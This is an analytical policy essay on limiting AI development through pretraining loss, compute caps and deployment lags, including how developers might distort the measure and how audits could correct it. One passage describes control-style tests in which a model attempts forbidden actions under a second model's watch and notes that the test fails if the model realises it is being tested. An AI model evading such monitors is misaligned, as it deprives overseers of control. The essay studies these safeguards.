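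Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed perform 10²⁵ FLOP in four weeks and 10²⁶ in about 40 weeks. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that a site satellites might overlook could train a model of that class in less than a year, if its owner had methods as good as Anthropic's. Plan A, a proposed framework, holds that countries could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN thinks unwatched clusters will soon be dangerous and may be already.

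Sales records and permits can make up for some of what satellites miss. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this effort covered only large sites, so determined inspectors could do better, but they still estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. If hostile actors held 100,000 of those, they could fill ten sites with 10,000 chips each.

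Inspectors with a complete register of chips would still miss some ways of lowering loss, such as averaging the weights of two models on a single machine. They would have to rely on people to report such cases, which is why MIRI's list of measures includes whistleblower programmes. An engineer who knows that the company keeps a better model than the one it declared can report it without measuring anything.

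### When the result arrives

A developer can calculate FLOP in advance, but can measure loss only after doing the computation. By the time the test shows a breach, the forbidden model exists and someone may have copied it. For an undeclared run, the test can only confirm what has already happened.

Inspectors have more room with a declared run because they can measure its loss during training. According to gw, outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of training text, and the limit is a loss of 1.96. By the corrected DeepMind formula, the model crosses the limit after about 82% of the tokens. If the whole run takes 14 weeks, the loss is falling by about 0.0003 a day at that point, so weekly checks would detect the crossing before the loss fell more than about 0.002 below the limit.

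The formula describes finished runs, and the loss follows it less smoothly during a run. For most of a run, the algorithm changes the weights in fairly large steps, and the developer reduces the step size (the learning rate) towards the end. The loss usually drops noticeably during this wind-down, so a half-finished model has a higher loss than it would have after a short wind-down. Its developer could stop before the loss reaches the limit, pass inspection, and then cross the limit with very little extra computation. Inspectors can prevent this by copying the model at each check and winding down the copy before measuring its loss.

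Preventing a breach altogether requires a forecast. Kaplan says that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and developers forecast the loss itself by training small versions first and extending the curve. How well this works depends on how far they have to extend it. Suppose a developer trains test models with 0.1% and 1% of the planned computation and gets losses of 0.90 and 0.82. The floor is unknown, so compare two guesses:

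| Assumed floor | Forecast at 10% of the computation | Forecast for the full run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.761 | 0.718 |
| 0.30 | 0.751 | 0.691 |

With a limit of 0.70, the run would be permitted under the first forecast and forbidden under the second. The two forecasts agree to within about 0.01 at ten times the size of the larger test, so a third test using 10% of the full run's compute would settle much of the dispute about the floor. Requiring such a test for a licence might be reasonable, and careful developers already do some of this work.

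A forecast from past models is much less reliable. An analyst who started from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and extended OpenAI's trend, a fall of 0.022 a year, would have predicted a loss of about 0.868 for November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761, so the forecast would have been wrong by 0.107, which is more than d. OpenAI's own staff had tried the new methods at small scale and could presumably have done much better, so a licensing body would need the company's test runs as well as its published curve. It would also have to monitor how the company ran the tests, because a developer who wants permission has an incentive to run them badly and so make the predicted loss too high. Even an honest forecast would be too high if the methods help more at large scale than at small scale.

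Even a late measurement comes before some of the danger. 机器之心 reports that one of Pachocki's reasons for using loss is that a laboratory can measure it before RL begins. Kaplan would combine the measurements with a proposal by Amodei that companies wait some days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. A test that takes an afternoon fits easily into that wait. It would not undo the training, but it would let inspectors act before the company started using the model.

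### How a developer could raise the figure

Companies usually cheat on tests by making a model look better. Under a limit on loss, they would gain by making it look worse.

Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, but it could still write excellent software if it had learned to avoid names with a Z in them. They say that an auditor would notice this at once but that subtler versions probably exist.

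Kaplan's reply to Pachocki lists several, as 机器之心 describes it:

- The developer can change how it winds down the learning rate at the end of training.
- It can add a second objective that competes with predicting the next token.
- It can train for something else entirely, as text diffusion models do.
- It can leave a mismatch between the format of the training text and that of the test.

None of these has to weaken the model that comes out of RL. Kaplan argues that once the measure becomes a limit, reasonable people start making choices that happen to spoil it, without setting out to cheat. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people have to meet it as a target.

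He also thinks that dodging the limit would have almost no downside for a company, a view that 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also reports. Neither customers nor employees use the raw pretraining loss, so nobody suffers when it gets worse. By contrast, a company that wanted a lower score on a broad index of ability would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an audit could more easily expose the lie.

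Stein-Perlman had made the same objection on the day Pachocki's article appeared, saying that it must be easy to raise loss while hardly hurting the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim replied that loss is harder to manipulate than most measures.

Keeping the reference text secret prevents a developer from raising the loss on that text specifically, but not from using the methods on Kaplan's list, which raise the loss on all text. Because of those methods, Davidmanheim's confidence seems too high unless somebody examines how the company trained the model.

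Kaplan's "almost nothing" leaves out one difficulty, however. He calls loss an excellent research tool, and the people who design a company's next model need an accurate figure to choose between methods. A company that reported a distorted loss would have to keep an accurate one for internal use. Its researchers would know about both, and evaluators with access to the company's experiment records could look for the accurate one. The deception would take little computation, but many people would have to keep quiet about it.

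### Honest choices that look like cheating

Developers can have legitimate reasons for some of the same choices. In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict several upcoming tokens at once, which can make training more efficient. In masked prediction, it fills in blanks using the words on both sides. Either might leave a model with a higher loss on ordinary next-token prediction than its ability would suggest. Larsen and colleagues doubt that anyone could always tell whether a company had chosen such an objective to escape the rule.

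The tokenizer can also distort the loss. Suppose it can write "cat" either as one token or as "c" followed by "at". Some developers vary the split during training to make a model more robust. If a model gives equal probability to two splits of each word and the test counts only one, every word adds an extra ln 2, or 0.693 nats, to the measured loss. At six bytes a word, that is about 0.12 nats per byte, nearly five times the d of 0.024 that corresponds to 0.1 per token on OpenAI's code. The text the model writes would look the same to a reader. Converting to bytes doesn't remove this error, because the byte count is the same for both splits.

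### Audits and corrective training

Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors check the training code and datasets for anything that seems designed to raise the loss. They also propose that auditors could briefly train a copy of the model before measuring it, to bring out abilities that the developer had obscured. Evaluators call this elicitation.

The second remedy could be a standard procedure. The auditors train a copy of the base model with plain next-token prediction on ordinary text in the standard format, which must differ from the reference set. They decay the learning rate to zero and then measure the loss. They do the same with the baseline model so that the comparison is fair.

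Such a pass would quickly restore a missing letter, and it would also supply a wind-down that the developer had skipped and get the model used to the test format. Training on one fixed way of splitting words should teach the model to stop dividing its probability between spellings. With a billion tokens of text, a trillion-weight model would need about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or half a day on 128 H100s at full speed. The great advantage is that nobody has to prove intent, because the corrected figure counts whether the company distorted the first one on purpose or by accident.

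The right amount of correction is debatable. A model that has learned only masked prediction may need far more than a billion tokens before it predicts from left to right as well as it could. But with a large enough budget, the auditors would be adding ability rather than uncovering it, and an honest developer of a weak model could fairly complain. A budget fixed as a share of the original training, perhaps 1%, would at least treat everyone alike. It would still miss a case that Larsen and colleagues raise, in which a company trains on data that worsens the loss in a way that a short correction can't easily undo. Auditors might find such data by reading the datasets, if the company showed them all of it.

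Both remedies also require deep access to the model. Auditors cannot correct a model through a commercial interface or from a published chart. A trusted execution environment would have to do more than calculate the loss. The parties would have to approve a training program for the protected hardware, and the hardware would have to be large enough to run it.

Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors will notice the worst manipulation and that the standard will improve with each case. They favour adopting even a simple limit on loss, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. A voluntary standard can be improved this way because the companies can meet and change the text within weeks. Amending a treaty takes longer and may need the consent of the government whose laboratory found the loophole.

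## Loss combined with other tests

Pachocki wanted his common limits to rest on loss "and other measurements", but did not say which. Kaplan named several in reply and added that outsiders should check them. Other critics would rather limit AI research itself than the models it produces.

### What Kaplan would measure besides loss

Kaplan wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people no longer control the process. He would keep loss as an early warning, since a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. According to 机器之心, he would also track three things: a broad capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including the share of the work people still do.

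The capability score makes up for the largest weakness of loss as a measure, because it rises when RL improves a model. Kaplan's argument that faking a low score would be very costly for a company is weaker for models that nobody sells. In September 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Customers could not have noticed if Anthropic had understated that model's score. Scores also depend on the test settings. Anthropic's chart puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at the settings offered to the public. A rule would have to require every company to test at the strongest settings.

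In a typical monitoring test, evaluators ask a model to do something forbidden during an ordinary task while a second model reads its reasoning and actions. They count how often the second model misses the violation. This comes much closer than loss to Pachocki's milestone because, unlike a falling loss, it shows whether the monitors are keeping up, provided that the model hasn't realised it is being tested.

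The speed-up of research is the hardest of the three to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed about 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips to test their ideas, and that the extra chips deserve part of the credit. He uses an equation by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

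progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI makes a company's researchers as productive as four times as many people and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples the computing power for experiments, progress becomes four times as fast. An evaluator who saw only the fourfold speedup and credited all of it to AI would overestimate AI's effect by a factor of nearly two.

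Outside evaluators would have to settle such questions, and some have started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its results. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and state its main conclusions. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

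Kaplan's scheme is therefore a good way to notice danger, but it is less clearly useful as a limit. Tracking four measures is easier than agreeing on the value of each at which a company must stop, and when a measure is disputed, as the speed-up is, a company will always have an argument for continuing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

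### Progress that accumulates under a limit

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project support a limit on loss but rank it below other ways of slowing AI. Their main reason is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit kept companies from using them in large models. Companies could then apply all these methods at once when the limit ended, and a company that broke the limit could do so earlier. This stock of unused methods is called an overhang. Kaplan also sees this problem. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises his reply as saying that laboratories could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

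Larsen and colleagues model how several proposals would each change AI ability over time. They treat the loss limit as a cap on general ability, which slightly overstates the overhang because Pachocki would let post-training continue. In their account, a company freed from the cap could return nearly to its original trend.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ability rises by one step a month. A limit holds it at zero for 12 months, and a company then needs three months to train a new model with everything it has learned. The table gives the month in which the company reaches each step.

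| Step of ability | No limit | Limit, research continues at full speed | Limit, research at half speed while it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | month 3 | month 15 | month 15 |
| 9 | month 9 | month 15 | month 15 |
| 15 | month 15 | month 15 | month 21 |

If research never slows, the limit delays step 3 by a year but does not delay step 15. Worse, the company goes from zero to step 15 in a single model, and nobody has been able to study the steps in between. If research runs at half speed during the limit, the lasting delay is six months. The value of a loss limit therefore depends heavily on how much it slows research, which nobody has measured. It would probably slow research somewhat, since researchers would have weaker models to help them and could not try their methods in the largest runs.

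Larsen and colleagues think the limit would still be beneficial. An overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and governments might lift the limit gradually or not at all.

They would like the proposal much more if it also limited algorithmic progress in pretraining. Loss could help measure that progress, because better algorithms reach a lower loss with the same computation. For example, auditors might ask a company to train a test model every quarter with 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, using its best methods. According to the corrected DeepMind formula, tripling efficiency would lower the test model's loss from 2.13 to about 2.07.

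But the company chooses which methods to put into the test, and it would have a strong incentive to leave out the best ones. Small tests also understate methods that help more in large runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the number of such methods in the past as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting computation will not work. For example, a company that stopped looking for new methods but kept buying chips would still gain more and more from the methods it already had.

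### Limiting research instead of models

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Stein-Perlman calls it crucial to limit AI research, but he thinks restricting the creation of models based on their ability is the wrong approach, and that using loss is a bad version of it. He would prefer a compute cap or, as a second choice, a deployment lag.

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In Dean and Larsen's version, that share covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing training data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI for these purposes. Every two weeks, the company would publish a breakdown of its computing use, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something else, and an auditor would check it. In their example of an uncapped company, this work takes 66% of all computing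 power. They propose a 15% cap from January 2027 and estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI at a runaway pace) by a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent disaster, and would use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

Greenblatt's equation gives a rough estimate of the effect. Cutting research compute from 66% to 15% of the total, with the same researchers, would slow progress to about 51% of its previous speed. If the AI systems that act as researchers had to shrink in proportion, the speed would drop to 23%. But the cap is a share of total compute, so a company that doubled its chips every year would return to its old amount of research compute in a little over two years.

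A deployment lag restricts the other input, the AI systems that do the research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, define a lag of X months as a rule that companies may use only models at least X months old for AI research, or models no more capable than those. A freeze instead sets a fixed limit on their ability. Under a three-month lag, Anthropic's researchers in November 2026 would have used the August model, which scores 175.8 on the company's index, instead of the new one, which scores 186.3. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's lag is now 14 days and that the proposed law would require 60 to 90 days.

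elifland and romeo judge compute caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would combine them if politics allowed. The cap slows progress at once, while a lag brings benefits over the longer term.

Neither scheme avoids the problem of accumulation. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that a company under a compute cap can move its chips back to research when the cap ends, and that a company under a lag already has the stronger models and can start using them. Unlike a loss limit, however, these schemes slow the research that would otherwise accumulate. Stein-Perlman's ranking therefore looks right for the purpose of slowing AI. It is less persuasive as an argument against measuring loss, since both of his preferred rules could use loss measurements. Enforcing a lag or a freeze requires establishing which models are equally capable, and loss gives an early indication. If a company reported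 that it had cut its research compute by three quarters but its loss kept falling as fast as before, auditors would have reason to check the reported cut.

The schemes also all need audited records of what a company's chips are doing, because a company could otherwise evade a rule on training by using chips nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, makes the same argument about nearly every restriction on AI research, including those that never mention computation.

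### A rule in three layers

A rule that only has to identify training for closer scrutiny can combine these measures, using the cheap ones to decide when anybody needs the expensive ones. The following wording is an illustration and comes from no law or proposal:

Under one combined rule, a process that uses less than 10²² FLOP is exempt from examination. The count includes the computation used to produce its training data and to make all other changes to the same model in the past year. Above that floor, a developer must register any process that changes a model's weights. The developer must also admit outside evaluators if the registered model's loss on the reference data falls below 0.788 or its score on an agreed capability index exceeds 170.

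The floor is the level at which MIRI's draft starts requiring approval. The loss trigger is 0.1 below GPT-5.2's loss on OpenAI's scale, though a real rule would state it per byte. The score trigger is roughly Fable 5's score on Anthropic's index. The evaluators would then run Kaplan's more demanding tests of the model's ability to evade monitors and speed up research, before the developer used the model in its own AI work.

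The table shows the rule applied to four invented cases. The amounts of computation for the last two come from earlier examples. In the RL run, a model with a trillion weights makes ten million attempts and is trained on a quarter of them.

| Case | FLOP | Loss | Capability score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pretraining run | 5 × 10²⁵ | 0.73 | not yet tested | registration, then evaluators |
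| Large RL run on an old base model | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.89 | rises from 150 to 172 | registration, then evaluators |
| Company fine-tunes a model on its own code | 6 × 10²⁰ | not measured | not measured | nothing |
| Student trains a small model | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ | not measured | not measured | nothing |

**The frontier run** has to be registered before it starts, which a definition based on loss alone could require only by relying on a forecast. Its loss then falls past 0.788 during pretraining, which triggers a review by evaluators before RL begins. The run's computation would not have brought it under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, whose thresholds are both 10²⁶ FLOP.

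A rule based only on loss would not cover the RL run, because its base model is weaker than GPT-5.2's. The index score would trigger the rule, but only if someone tests the model during training. The rule could require a test after every 10²³ FLOP, which would mean three tests during this run. Because there is no other trigger, the rule could miss the run if the index contains few tests of the skill that the RL tasks taught, or if the developer hides what the model can do.

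**The company's fine-tune** falls well below the floor of 10²² FLOP if done once, but a bank that repeated it every fortnight would pass the floor in the seventeenth round, within a year. If the bank's model came from a frontier laboratory, its loss would already be below 0.788, so the bank would then face an evaluation. The rule needs an exception for models that evaluators have already examined, as long as neither the loss nor the score has improved on the examined version by more than a small margin. Both conditions are necessary, because a flat loss alone doesn't show that a model has learned nothing dangerous.

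A one-line floor on computation exempts the student from inspection, and nobody has to decide whether a fall in loss from 10.8 to 3.3 is a lot of training. This was the hardest case to handle with a baseline.

### What loss adds to compute

In this rule, loss matters most for training runs between the floor and the old thresholds. If two developers each use 10²⁵ FLOP, and one reaches a loss of 0.90 with poor methods while the other reaches 0.76 with excellent ones, a count of operations treats them alike. A threshold of 10²⁶ misses both, and a threshold just under 10²⁵ covers both, which imposes the burden on weaker companies that Sacks complained of. With loss as the trigger, the weaker developer fills in a registration form and the stronger one admits evaluators. A later gain in efficiency would not exempt the stronger developer from evaluation.

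The capability score would also separate the two developers, but only after post-training, whereas loss separates them earlier. Using both measures also makes cheating harder. If a developer raises its model's loss with one of Kaplan's tricks, the model remains just as capable, so its capability score would still trigger an evaluation, only later. If a developer deliberately makes its model do badly on the capability tests, it still has to explain the model's low loss. To hide a frontier pretraining run, a developer would have to distort both figures without any evaluator or employee noticing.

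A loss test adds nothing below the floor. But the parties would have to lower the floor as training became more efficient, and the test would then become more useful. It could quickly clear most of the small developers that the lower floor brought in, though each would first have to submit a model for testing.

Some models need a different compute floor. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than for other models. Such a model has no meaningful loss on ordinary text, and it would score very low on a general capability index. The third layer would therefore need a separate trigger for biology. Until one exists, registered biological models would have to go straight to the evaluators.
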